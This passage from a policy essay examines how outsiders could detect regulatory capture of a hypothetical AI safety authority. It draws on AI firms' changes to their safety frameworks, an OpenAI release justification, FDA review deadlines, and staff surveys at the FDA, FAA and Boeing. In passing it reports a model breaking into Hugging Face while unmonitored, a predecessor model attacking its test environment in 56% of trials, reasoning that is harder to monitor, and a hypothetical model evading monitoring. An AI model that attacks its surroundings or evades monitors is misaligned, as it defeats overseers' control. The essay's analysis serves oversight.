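Early consultation could also make shared wording misleading to an investigator at the joint laboratory. The authority's staff might tell a team how to describe a risk properly, and the team might copy the staff's sentences into its submission. The authority's reasons would then match the submission, even though the authority wrote the words first. An investigator should therefore compare the reasons with the team's first draft. Low overlap also proves little, because anyone can have a language model reword a document in seconds.

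### When the standard changes

The nuclear audit also raised the problem of changing standards. The NRC kept adding requirements for licence renewal as it gained experience, and an industry executive asked whether earlier applications had therefore lacked the substance to deserve approval. An agency rule requires the NRC to document its justification for imposing new positions on plants, but its staff and its inspector general disagreed about whether the rule covered renewal applicants. A safety authority needs a rule like this even more when it loosens its standard, because the change can settle a case before anybody votes on it. The explanation for the change is therefore part of the reasoning for every approval that depends on it.

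AI companies have often changed their safety frameworks without such an explanation. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening without a log of changes and the reasons for them. All twelve companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. It is difficult to show that a company now accepts more risk if it has never said how much is acceptable.

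Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 replaced the pledge with published risk reports and roadmaps for safety work. The AI publication Transformer titled its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

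Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the less careful ones will set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This might well be true. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, so it needs to explain what it has learnt since, for example that its rivals would not adopt similar pledges.

The change also affects the answer to the third question on the checklist. Bad safety evidence alone required a pause under the old pledge. Under the new policy, the answer also depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, which has nothing to do with whether the model is dangerous. The company may still choose to pause, as it did when it postponed a training run that November, but outsiders can no longer predict this from the safety evidence alone.

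OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, less than two weeks after saying that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It wanted the framework to cover training as well as deployment, because developing and testing models internally had become riskier. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

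The timing looks suspicious because OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its strictest rule just when the rule first applied to a real model. The threshold Astra crossed had until then "remained theoretical", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

However, the changes the company had already made were stricter and expensive, and a company that only wanted to escape its own rule probably would not have made them first. It now monitored all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, used tools, as well as every use of Astra with tools. It estimated that this added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

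The August post didn't include the new wording, though, and a company can combine tighter monitoring with a looser rule about when to stop. Anyone comparing the new framework with the old one should look first for OpenAI's 2025 clause requiring safeguards while a Critical model is still under development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

The direction in which an authority changes a standard over time can help to distinguish learning from accommodation. If experience is as likely to tighten a standard as to loosen it, the chance that eight changes in a row all loosen it is 1 in 256. Such a run isn't conclusive, because an authority that began with a deliberately cautious standard would also loosen it more often than it tightened it. But that authority should have said at the start that it was being cautious.

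The authority can also compare the old and new standards by judging a pending model under both and publishing both results. If the model passes under both, the change did not affect the decision. If it passes only under the new standard, the authority should explain what it has learnt about the danger. If it cites only the drawbacks of delay, that would suggest accommodation.

### "Path to Astra" against the checklist

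OpenAI judged Astra under its existing framework and set out its case in *Path to Astra*, published shortly before the release. The post gives the company's reasons rather than those of its Safety and Security Committee, but it is one of the more detailed release justifications of 2026.

It does well on part of the first question. The framework had defined the Critical level in advance. A model can reach that level by exploiting unknown flaws without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended systems given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, even though this triggered stricter requirements and so went against the company's commercial interest.

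The evidence for that conclusion is fairly good. Astra scored 100% on a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

The standard for the safeguards is much vaguer. OpenAI believed that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it gave no figure for what would be sufficient. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is a large improvement, yet Astra still failed to refuse about one request in 12. OpenAI's other layers of protection, such as misuse classifiers, may catch those requests, but the post doesn't give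 a failure rate for all the layers together.

The post handles contrary evidence unevenly. OpenAI was suspicious of a result that made Astra look too capable, but not of one that made it look well behaved. For the second result, OpenAI gave the models the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, along with tempting chances to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI warned that these figures don't describe normal use, but the post doesn't give the number of tests. Zero attempts in 100 tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and zero in 20 with a rate of up to 14%. OpenAI also doesn't discuss whether Astra might have recognised the trap.

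The most serious omission is OpenAI's own admission, in the *Safety overview*, that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI presents monitoring of the model's written reasoning as a second line of defence, so the admission bears directly on whether that defence works.

OpenAI also claimed that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and its retrospective testing may support this. But the company hadn't been monitoring the model involved, so the more pressing question was how it would ensure that staff applied the safeguards everywhere they were needed. The wider monitoring it announced in August partly addresses this.

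In the post, OpenAI did not name any result that would have led it to refuse to launch. It wrote that it was still carrying out "a new wave of red-teaming", in which testers attack the safeguards, but it had already concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. It could have said what finding would make it postpone the launch.

OpenAI's conditions are real, but it didn't say when access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities would widen beyond the first small group of testers. OpenAI also accepted some inconvenience for paying customers, which a company that ignored the risks would have little reason to do. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards might wrongly interrupt legitimate work, and for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task would stop.

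The post doesn't answer the fifth question. It doesn't state which safeguards OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended for Astra or whether any members disagreed. Nobody may have objected, or OpenAI may have left the objections out.

### Reviewers who publish their disagreements

An outside review can fill part of this gap. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, starting with a pilot report on the risk that the company's models would sabotage the work people gave them. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but also published its disagreements with parts of the argument.

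A review that agrees with a conclusion but identifies weak steps in the argument is more useful than a plain endorsement. The reviewer has evidently read the argument, so her agreement means more. Readers can also see whether Anthropic addresses the criticism in its next report. If Anthropic repeats a disputed argument unchanged or drops it without comment, readers learn something about how the company responds to evidence.

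METR still depends on the company for access, and many outside reviews have a narrower purpose. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which assesses whether a company followed its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough. Only an adequacy review would assess whether Astra's 91.5% refusal rate was high enough.

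Homewood and colleagues also describe several levels of disclosure. At the minimal level, the public learns only that a review took place. Even at the most comprehensive level, the company publishes a summary and shares the detailed results privately. A summary can easily leave out a disagreement, so a joint laboratory's founding agreement should require reviewers to publicly list any objection the authority has not resolved.

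### Reasons that pass the checklist and still mislead

An official can write an excellent justification after the delegates have decided for other reasons. She would know which objections to answer and could choose conditions that the laboratory was going to meet anyway. To make this harder, the authority could ask a staff member to write the strongest case for refusal before the vote, and store a copy that nobody can edit. Auditors could then check whether the published reasons respond to that case or to an easier one invented later.

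Boilerplate is easier to spot, because a reader can cover the model's name and ask whether the text could describe any other model. The nuclear auditors found a passage in both an application and an NRC report that described a programme for checking bolts as "continually upgraded based on industry experience, research, and routine program performance", which would fit almost any plant in the country. Some repetition is honest, though. If the joint laboratory's 24 proposals cover only eight models, the reasons for approving a model's internal use may properly repeat much of what the authority wrote when it approved the training.

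Security can also justify leaving things out. OpenAI was still reporting the two unknown flaws to the people who maintain the affected software, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. But a pass mark, a failure rate or the number of tests rarely reveals how to attack anything. Where the authority removes a passage, it can mark the gap and state the type of reason for the removal, and an auditor can check whether the missing text supports the conclusion.

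The hardest problem is a delegate who reasons sincerely but has come to see the models as the laboratory's researchers do. She would name the contrary evidence she considers strongest. But she might leave out the objection that worries outsiders most, because she and her friends at the laboratory stopped taking it seriously a year ago. Outsiders could not detect this from a single set of reasons.

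Comparing an official's published reasons across several proposals might help outsiders tell captured assent from genuine agreement. Suppose she dismisses a failed test of the director's flagship model because the testers used unrealistic prompts. Six months later, another flagship passes a test with the same kind of prompts, and she cites the result as strong evidence of safety. She may believe what she wrote both times, but the weight she gives the test depends on whether the model passed.

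## Timing relative to schedules

An official can write excellent reasons after a vote, but she can't easily change the day on which the vote took place. Outsiders who suspect that an authority works to the laboratory's timetable can look for three patterns:

1. Approvals bunch just before a deadline.
2. Reviews get shorter when a project is running late.
3. Difficult cases take no longer than easy ones.

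Each pattern suggests that something other than the evidence determines when a review ends. The cause could be a minister who wants a launch before a summit, but it could also be a statute, a holiday or a backlog. American drug approvals are the best-studied example, because researchers know the deadlines, the approval dates and what later happened to the drugs.

### The drug-review clock

Before 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take as long as it liked to review a new drug, and its critics complained mainly that it was slow. Under that year's Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies would pay fees, and in return the FDA would hire more staff and review nine drugs in ten by a deadline. The deadline was six months for drugs that promised a significant improvement, which got "priority" review, and 12 months for the rest. Congress cut the standard deadline to ten months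 in 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. But a drug that was already late could no longer count towards the target, so the staff had less reason to hurry.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the hazard of approval, the chance that a drug still under review is approved that month. The table gives the hazards for standard drugs relative to a common baseline.

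| When the company submitted the drug | Hazard in month 10 | Hazard in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deadlines | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Under the 12-month deadline | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| Under the 10-month deadline | 7.8 | 3.8 |

When Congress moved the deadline two months earlier in 1997, the peak in approvals moved with it. The drugs themselves can't easily explain this, because there is no reason they would have become ready for approval that much sooner. Priority drugs followed the same pattern. Their hazard of approval was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it had fallen about twelvefold by the eighth. However, the drop after the ten-month deadline was too small to rule out chance.

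### Whether the rushed drugs were less safe

The bunching of approvals before deadlines would be harmless if it only meant that the FDA had stopped letting finished files sit. In 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported more safety problems among drugs approved just before their deadlines. FDA officials disputed the finding in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that year. The 2012 study covered a longer period and checked the result with several statistical methods.

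It compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at any other time under the deadline system, 337 in all. It adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. Drugs approved just before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They also drew more safety alerts.

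The estimates are imprecise because withdrawals are rare. The study's standard errors imply a 95% range of about 1.2 to 8.7 for boxed warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. The researchers also couldn't assign drugs to approval dates at random, so they matched similar drugs, but a drug that takes the whole ten months may still be riskier in ways that no database records.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the harm came from the last stage of review, when FDA staff settle the wording of a drug's label and consult outside experts. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained that they had to rush the labels. A hurried reviewer might therefore be right to approve a drug but get its warning wrong. Similarly, a hurried AI safety authority might be right to approve a model but fail to think through which customers should get it.

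FDA officials returned to the question in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), which used the agency's internal records on 219 drugs that companies submitted from November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. Mezher (2017) reported in *FDA Officials* that the closeness of an approval to its deadline did not predict a later boxed warning or safety withdrawal. Priority drugs were about three and a half times as likely to get a later boxed warning, but the officials pointed out that doctors accept more risk from a drug for a more serious disease.

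This weakens the case against the deadlines but doesn't refute it. The officials had a stake in the answer, and two of them had signed the 2008 criticism. Their sample included only 11 withdrawals, so if half the drugs had won approval near the deadline, even a split of eight to three would have been compatible with chance. The sample also began in late 1997, which left out the years of the 12-month deadline. There is strong evidence that deadlines shifted the timing of decisions, but only suggestive and disputed evidence that they made the decisions worse.

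None of these studies can measure how well the FDA tells good drugs from bad ones, because they cover only drugs it approved. Any good drugs it rejected in a hurry would be missing from the data.

### Deadlines that nobody set

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found bunching where there was no formal deadline at all. If approvals were spread evenly over the year, about 8% would fall in December. In the United States the figure was 15%, and across the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea it was 21%. (The American figure is probably more reliable. Outside the United States the researchers used a commercial database and counted from the date on which a drug was registered or launched.)

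Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and in the week before the Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West. Drug companies could not easily have arranged this, and the FDA's budget cycle does not explain the December rush because its financial year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think the reviewers wanted to finish pending work before a break.

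Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects, and the excess was larger in years when more of the approvals fell in December. Such reports are a rough measure because widely used drugs generate more of them, but the American result held after adjusting for each drug's use. December drugs were also no more novel than others.

The researchers worked out when each American drug was due for a decision, and found that drugs due in December were no more dangerous than others. This counts against the idea that companies timed their riskiest applications for a lax December review. But it also makes the cause harder to identify, because the extra harm was among drugs that reviewers actually approved in December, and those may have differed in some way the researchers couldn't see.

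The reviewers could also have finished their pending reviews by rejecting drugs. Cohen and colleagues suggest that they lean towards approval because politicians and journalists count approvals, companies and patients complain about rejections, and the harm from a bad approval takes years to appear. An AI safety authority would face much the same incentives. Its errors under pressure would then favour the laboratory even if nobody there had tried to influence it, so bunched approvals followed by bad outcomes would not prove capture.

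### Whose deadline it is

The reason for a deadline can help outsiders tell haste from capture. A review might have a deadline because the law requires one, because staff are going on holiday, or because the laboratory's director has promised customers a product. If an authority hurries equally for all three, it is probably overworked or badly organised. If it lets the legal deadline slip when the evidence is poor but never misses the director's launch date, capture is a much better explanation.

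The origin of a deadline isn't always clear. The drug industry helped to shape the 1992 deadlines and paid for the staff who had to meet them, so a critic could call the deadlines the industry's own. But patient groups also wanted faster approvals, and Congress imposed the deadlines openly. By Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, the critic would still have to show that the industry turned policy away from the public interest.

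The expected approval can also determine the launch date. A sensible director waits for a hint that the authority is nearly satisfied before she books a date. The approval will then come shortly before the launch every time, even though the launch date didn't influence it. An investigator therefore needs to know when the director first chose the date. If she chose it before the safety tests began, she can't have based it on their results.

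The 1997 change to the drug deadlines suggests that outsiders can also check what happens when a date moves. Suppose a competitor announces a new model and the director brings her launch forward by three weeks. If the authority's decision also moves forward by three weeks, with no new evidence and no extra staff, the launch date is driving the review.

A missed deadline can be strong evidence of independence. In January 2026 Reuters reported that FDA reviewers had delayed two decisions under a fast-track programme that the Trump administration had created for selected drugs. They delayed one by two weeks because of doubts about the trial data and the drug's potential for abuse, and the other by more than a month after reports of serious side effects, including a death. The reviewers' political superiors had set the timetable, so a reviewer who cared only about pleasing them would have had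 little reason to delay. The FDA could still have approved both drugs later on the same evidence, however. Reuters learned of the delays from internal documents, so outsiders who relied on announcements might have missed them.

Outsiders can also compare how approvals turn out later. If those that bunch before launch dates turn out as well as the rest, the authority may just be finishing its work on time. If they turn out worse, and approvals that bunch before legal deadlines don't, someone should examine what the director said to the authority in the two weeks before launch.

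### Astra's 27 days

OpenAI warned publicly on 7 August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It formally placed the model at that level 25 days later, on 1 September, and began the rollout on 3 September.

The review probably started before 1 September. OpenAI had suspected the result for weeks and had spent August tightening its security, so the designation may have been the last step in a long process. If the review had started only with the designation, the two days before the rollout would be alarming, since that is far too short to review a model with such abilities.

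The 27 days are also less informative than they seem. They don't include any testing before 7 August, and outsiders don't know how many of them the board's Safety and Security Committee spent on the evidence. It could have had the full results for three weeks, or received them on the last weekend of August.

The most useful missing date is OpenAI's original planned launch date. The company said it had slowed Astra's release, which is some evidence that safety concerns changed the schedule. If it had planned to launch in early August, it delayed the launch by about a month. If it had always planned to launch in early September, the security work fit into the time available, and we could infer little from the dates about what OpenAI would have done if the work had run over.

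OpenAI's next decision is a better sign, at least about its management. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a day before a developer conference, when it had an obvious reason to show a new model.

### Reports of shortened testing

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for its GPT-4o model, and that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush their tests to meet it. The team squeezed the tests into about a week. According to the newspaper's sources, the company had sent out invitations to the launch party before testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

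If the account is right, an interested party chose the date before it had the evidence, and the review was shortened to meet that date. That is close to what an investigator would expect from captured assent. But a member of the team told the newspaper that the tests, though rushed, were sufficient, and the story doesn't establish that the company would have launched after a bad result.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers inside and outside OpenAI said they now had days to assess a new model, where they had once had months. A person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

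Automation is a good explanation for some of the lost time. A computer can run in an afternoon a set of questions that once took people weeks. But it doesn't obviously replace a tester who, in her second month, finds a problem nobody had known to test for. The length of a review is therefore a poor measure by itself, and it would help to know which kinds of work the company had dropped. Both newspapers relied largely on unnamed sources. Their reports described the company's own testing and don't show how an independent authority would behave under the same pressure.

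### The dates the joint laboratory would need

The joint laboratory's 24 approvals would be easier to interpret with a good calendar. For each proposal, the authority would have to log:

- when somebody first set the launch date or decision date, who set it, and every later change with the reason
- when each set of test results was due and when it arrived
- when the authority's staff first saw a draft, and how many hours they spent on the review
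- how difficult the staff expected the case to be, written down before the review began
- when the members got the complete file and when they voted
- any safety problem that came to light afterwards, with its date

Staff hours matter because a file can sit unread for six weeks and then get one day of attention. Without a record of those hours, outsiders could mistake a backlog for careful thought.

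A simple test can detect whether approvals bunch just before launch with as few as 24 decisions. Suppose the authority is equally likely to finish a review on any of the 60 days before the planned launch. About four of 24 approvals should then fall in the last ten days, and eight or more would do so by chance only about 4% of the time. If the true share of approvals falling in those ten days were half, the test would detect the bunching 97% of the time.

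This would still reveal little about capture, because people would be expected to bunch their decisions near deadlines anyway. A more useful test compares decisions made under the director's deadlines with those made under everyone else's, but it takes far longer. The table shows how many decisions the authority would need to make for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, assuming half fall under each kind of deadline.

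| Approvals in the last ten days before the director's deadlines | Approvals in the last ten days before other deadlines | Decisions needed | Years at 12 decisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 46 | 4 |
| 50% | 25% | 116 | 10 |
| 50% | 40% | 776 | 65 |

Two years of decisions wouldn't be enough even for the top row. Comparing later outcomes would be harder still. The 2012 drug study produced very wide ranges even with 337 approvals, a number the joint laboratory would need 28 years to reach.

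Review times have the same problem. An investigator could check whether the cases staff expected to be difficult took longer, but with 24 decisions she couldn't rule out chance unless the correlation was above about 0.4. Even if the true correlation were 0.5, she would miss it more than a quarter of the time.

She might learn more from the projects that ran late. When test results arrive late, either the review gets shorter or the decision moves. One way to measure this is:

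share absorbed = days of review lost / days the results were late

Suppose the director promises the member states in June that a model will launch on 1 December. The authority plans to receive the results on 1 November and vote on 28 November. The results arrive 12 days late, but the authority still votes on 28 November. The review loses all 12 days, so the share of the delay taken from review time is 1. On another project, the deadline comes from the laboratory's founding agreement. The results are again 12 days late, but the authority extends the deadline by 10 days. The review loses only 2 days, so the share is about 0.17.

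One such pair proves little, because the staff may have read good drafts of the first file in October, or the second model may have been harder to assess. But if the investigator matched six pairs of similar projects and the director's project lost more review time in every pair, that would happen by chance only once in 64 times. She should also check that the authority had the power to extend both deadlines. If it could not delay the director's launch, the problem is its mandate.

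Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank" for drugs that regulators approve in a rush, with a second look after the holiday. The joint laboratory could do the same whenever the authority approves a model in the last ten days before the director's date. A few customers could have the model on 1 December, and everyone else would wait until the members had read the file again in January, with no launch to meet. If the members kept finding problems they had missed in November, the investigator would know that the date had affected their judgement. She would still have to find out whether anyone had intended that effect.

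## Staff surveys and what staff can safely say

An investigator who suspects that a launch date cut a review short could ask the staff who did the review. The authority's 60 staff at the joint laboratory check the tests and write the reports that delegates read before voting. Because staff see the evidence first, they may know about influence that doesn't show in the votes, reasons or dates.

Suppose an analyst writes that a model evaded its monitoring in three tests out of ten, and her manager changes this to "monitoring was broadly effective". She objects in writing, but the manager decides the objection is too technical to forward. A month later the authority moves her to another team. The delegates will see a reassuring report but not her objection, and her transfer will look routine.

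Outsiders have trouble interpreting a transfer even when they hear about it. In the summer of 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, who led the team that assessed catastrophic risks, to a job focused on AI reasoning. According to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, the company said he would still work on core AI safety. Outsiders could only guess whether OpenAI wanted him out of the way or needed him elsewhere, though his team probably had a better idea.

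### Scientists at the drug regulator

In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists (an advocacy group) and an organisation for public employees sent a 38-question survey to 5,918 FDA scientists. Only 997 (17%) replied. Most respondents were senior, and nearly a third had worked at the agency for more than 15 years.

The most direct question was whether anyone had told respondents, "for non-scientific reasons, to inappropriately exclude or alter technical information" or their conclusions in an FDA document. The group's summary says that 18% of respondents had been told to do so, but the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Scientists Report Their Safety Concerns in Poll* and California Healthline's *FDA Scientists Report Pressure To Alter Findings* both give 15%. The difference may depend on whether the total includes people who skipped the question. In addition, 36% did not feel they could raise public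 health concerns inside the agency without fear of retaliation.

The FDA called the survey unscientific and complained of leading questions. The complaint about wording was reasonable, because the word "inappropriately" meant that respondents had to judge their managers as well as report what happened. A scientist who wrote a weak paragraph may see its removal as interference even if the manager who cut it considers that editing.

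The low response is a bigger problem. If a share r of the staff reply, and a share p of those who reply say yes, then the share of the whole staff who would say yes lies between

r × p and r × p + (1 − r)

The lower figure is the share who would have said yes if none of the nonrespondents would have, and the upper figure is the share if all of them would have. For the FDA the range is about 3% to 86%, so we can't tell from the survey whether such requests were rare or routine. But even the lower figure represents about 150 scientists, which is a lot of people reporting improper requests, so a survey with a poor response can still be useful as a count of reports. Because the replies were anonymous, though, an investigator couldn't ask those 150 scientists for the documents.

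The Union of Concerned Scientists repeated the survey in 2011 and again got 997 replies, this time from 14% of the scientists it asked. It reported that 25% more respondents than in 2006 thought the FDA was protecting public health effectively, though 40% thought business interests had too much influence on the agency's decisions. The change may reflect either real improvement at the agency or a different mix of respondents, because more than four in five of the scientists asked in each survey did not reply.

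Jesse Goodman, the FDA's chief scientist, pointed out the low response to both surveys but still singled out scientists' fear of retribution as a concern, according to GBH's *FDA Scientists Feel A Little Better About Where They Work* (2012). His reaction somewhat supports the finding on fear, but it doesn't confirm that anyone improperly altered a document.

### The aviation regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had its staff surveyed after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. In late 2019, MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, invited all 7,147 people in the agency's aviation safety branch to take part, and 1,814 (25%) did. It then held 25 focus groups with 93 people and reported in February 2020. The report is in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Records*, which contains documents from a congressional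 inquiry into the aircraft.

In MITRE's survey of FAA staff, 49% of respondents disagreed with the statement that the agency makes data-driven decisions about safety regardless of external pressure, and 34% said that fear of retribution was one factor that may prevent employees from reporting safety issues. The retribution item is about employees in general, so a respondent could agree without ever having felt threatened.

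MITRE gave a margin of error of about two percentage points, which would be right for a random sample of 1,814 people, but staff chose whether to respond. The share of the whole branch who would have cited fear of retribution could be anywhere from 9% to 83%, by the same calculation as for the FDA.

The focus groups were more helpful because they showed where the fear came from. Staff mostly trusted their immediate managers, and 77% of survey respondents felt that their manager listened to their safety concerns even when he disagreed. They were more reluctant to take a problem higher up. They said that formal punishment was rare, but that a person who complained might miss a promotion or lose her place on a team. Similarly, a scientist told the FDA survey in 2006 that interference usually came from the directors of the agency's centres or from above them. An investigator at the joint laboratory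 should therefore find out at which level a report changed.

The focus groups were also incomplete. A participant said some colleagues had turned down the invitation because they were afraid to speak.

Documents support part of what the staff described. Two weeks before the survey began, the committee's leaders wrote to the FAA about two cases in which FAA managers had overruled the agency's specialists after Boeing objected. In one, specialists thought that the 737 MAX's rudder cable needed more protection from flying engine parts. At least six of them refused to endorse a paper that offered Boeing a way to comply without changing the design. In January 2017, an FAA expert panel concluded that it lacked the information to find the design compliant. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later anyway, and its managers then upheld the paper.

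The other case concerned lightning protection on the Boeing 787. The FAA office that oversees Boeing rejected a design change on 22 February 2019, Boeing appealed, and FAA management accepted the change a week later. The committee's leaders conceded that management might have had reasonable explanations. The cases therefore confirm what staff told MITRE, that managers overruled specialists, but they don't show that managers did so to please Boeing.

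The FAA itself accepted that it had "work to do to address problems in safety culture", as FlightGlobal reported, but it did not publish the assessment. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022), Congress learned of the findings from leaked excerpts and then required the agency to survey its safety staff every year. The FAA also set up a confidential reporting system, which had received about 400 reports by January 2022. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the new survey the agency built to meet the requirement.

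### Boeing's certifiers

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who are supposed to act in the FAA's interest. Like safety staff inside an AI laboratory, they assess the company that decides their pay and promotion.

Boeing surveyed employees in November 2016, at the height of the certification work on the 737 MAX. DeFazio and Larsen, the members of Congress who led the inquiry, report that 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. They don't give the number of respondents or the response rate, so readers can't work out a range for the whole group. Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* uses the weaker phrase "potential undue pressure" and adds that the survey covered various airliners.

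Some of the results also favored Boeing. *From WSJ*, a Wall Street Journal report copied to an online forum, says that more than 80% of respondents were confident that the company had procedures for handling excessive pressure. The FAA had separately interviewed dozens of representatives and found that they understood how to report such pressure. But people can know the procedure and still be afraid to use it. If both percentages refer to the same respondents, at least 9% were confident that procedures existed but worried about what would happen to anyone who reported pressure.

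Later inquiries partly supported the representatives' concerns. The FAA opened two investigations of Boeing's certification programme, in June 2019 and March 2020. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) said the press had linked them to undue pressure. In August 2020 the FAA proposed fining the company $1.25 million, though a proposed fine is only an allegation. By then Boeing had created a central group to investigate allegations of undue pressure, according to *FAA employees report industry pressure, question agency safety push*.

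The inquiry also found a warning that turned out to be right. Both 737 MAX crashes involved MCAS, a program that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing engineer who was also an authorized representative asked in December 2015 whether the program was vulnerable if that sensor failed. Boeing later told the committee that its technical experts and pilots had considered whether a faulty sensor might trigger the program repeatedly, and had decided that flight crews could cope. At the time, this probably looked like an ordinary disagreement between engineers, so a survey with questions only about pressure might have missed it.

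An individual, not Boeing, gave the survey results to Congress, so outsiders learned of both aviation surveys only because somebody bypassed management. Before it surveys staff, the joint laboratory's authority should therefore commit to publishing the results.

### Errors in both directions

A survey can make a captured authority look healthy. Frightened staff may ignore it, or give safe answers because they doubt that it's anonymous. FAA engineers told MITRE that their work was so specialised that someone could work out who wrote a report even without a name on it. The same could happen in an authority with a staff of 60, where perhaps only two people understand a particular test.

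The response rate would matter a great deal to the joint laboratory. In each row of the table, about a fifth of respondents say a manager has softened one of their findings.

| Response rate | People who answer | Report a softened finding | Possible share of all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 | 3 | 5% to 80% |
| 50% | 30 | 6 | 10% to 60% |
| 82% | 49 | 10 | 17% to 35% |

A small agency can get most of its staff to answer a survey, though a high response rate doesn't guarantee honest answers. The NTSB, a small US agency that investigates transport accidents, got an 82% response to its staff survey in 2020, when the average across the government was 44%.

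Critics may also have left before the survey. Suppose 15 of the 60 staff have had a finding softened, and ten of those resign. If the authority replaces them with newcomers who haven't yet had this happen, the true share falls from 25% to 8%, and next year's survey will seem to show a large improvement.

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI as of May 2024. Some said they had lost confidence in the company, and OpenAI had reportedly fired two for alleged leaks. A survey of those who stayed would have missed all eight. Six months earlier, 95% of the staff had signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring back Sam Altman. They may have been right about him, and some may have signed because everyone around them was, which would be preference falsification. Either way, an outsider can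 learn very little from the 95% support about whether the company's safety decisions were good.

High morale is hardest to interpret when staff share the laboratory's outlook. If most of the authority's analysts used to work at the laboratory and think its critics are alarmists, nobody will need to pressure them. They will enjoy their jobs and truthfully report no interference, and the authority could still approve unsafe models. Nearly a quarter of the FDA scientists who replied in 2011 had worked for an industry they now regulated. That experience may have made them better reviewers, more sympathetic to industry, or both. The National Academies warn that surveys alone don't reliably detect beliefs that everyone in an organisation takes for granted.

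Surveys can also make an honest authority look captured, because people with a grievance have more reason to reply and their complaints are the ones that get quoted. About half of the FDA respondents in 2006 also wrote an essay, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS Food and Drug Administration Survey* presents selected excerpts from these essays.

An employee can also describe pressure accurately but misjudge its effects. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737 MAX, urged Boeing in 2018 to pause production because of exhausted workers and quality problems, but Boeing didn't slow down. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee concluded that the company had put its schedule first, but found no evidence that the problems he identified contributed to either crash.

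Ordinary professional disagreement can look like interference too. An analyst whose manager overrules her may blame the laboratory when the manager just read the evidence differently. Some FAA managers told MITRE that their specialists followed the regulations too much "by the book" and didn't understand how the agency weighed risks. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, when FDA scientists had to name the largest barrier to timely decisions in 2011, 25.7% chose scientific uncertainty or disagreement and 11.5% chose the influence of industry.

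Questions about events are better than questions about feelings, because somebody can check the answers. The authority's staff could answer these:

- In the past 12 months, has anyone changed one of your conclusions without new evidence? In which report?
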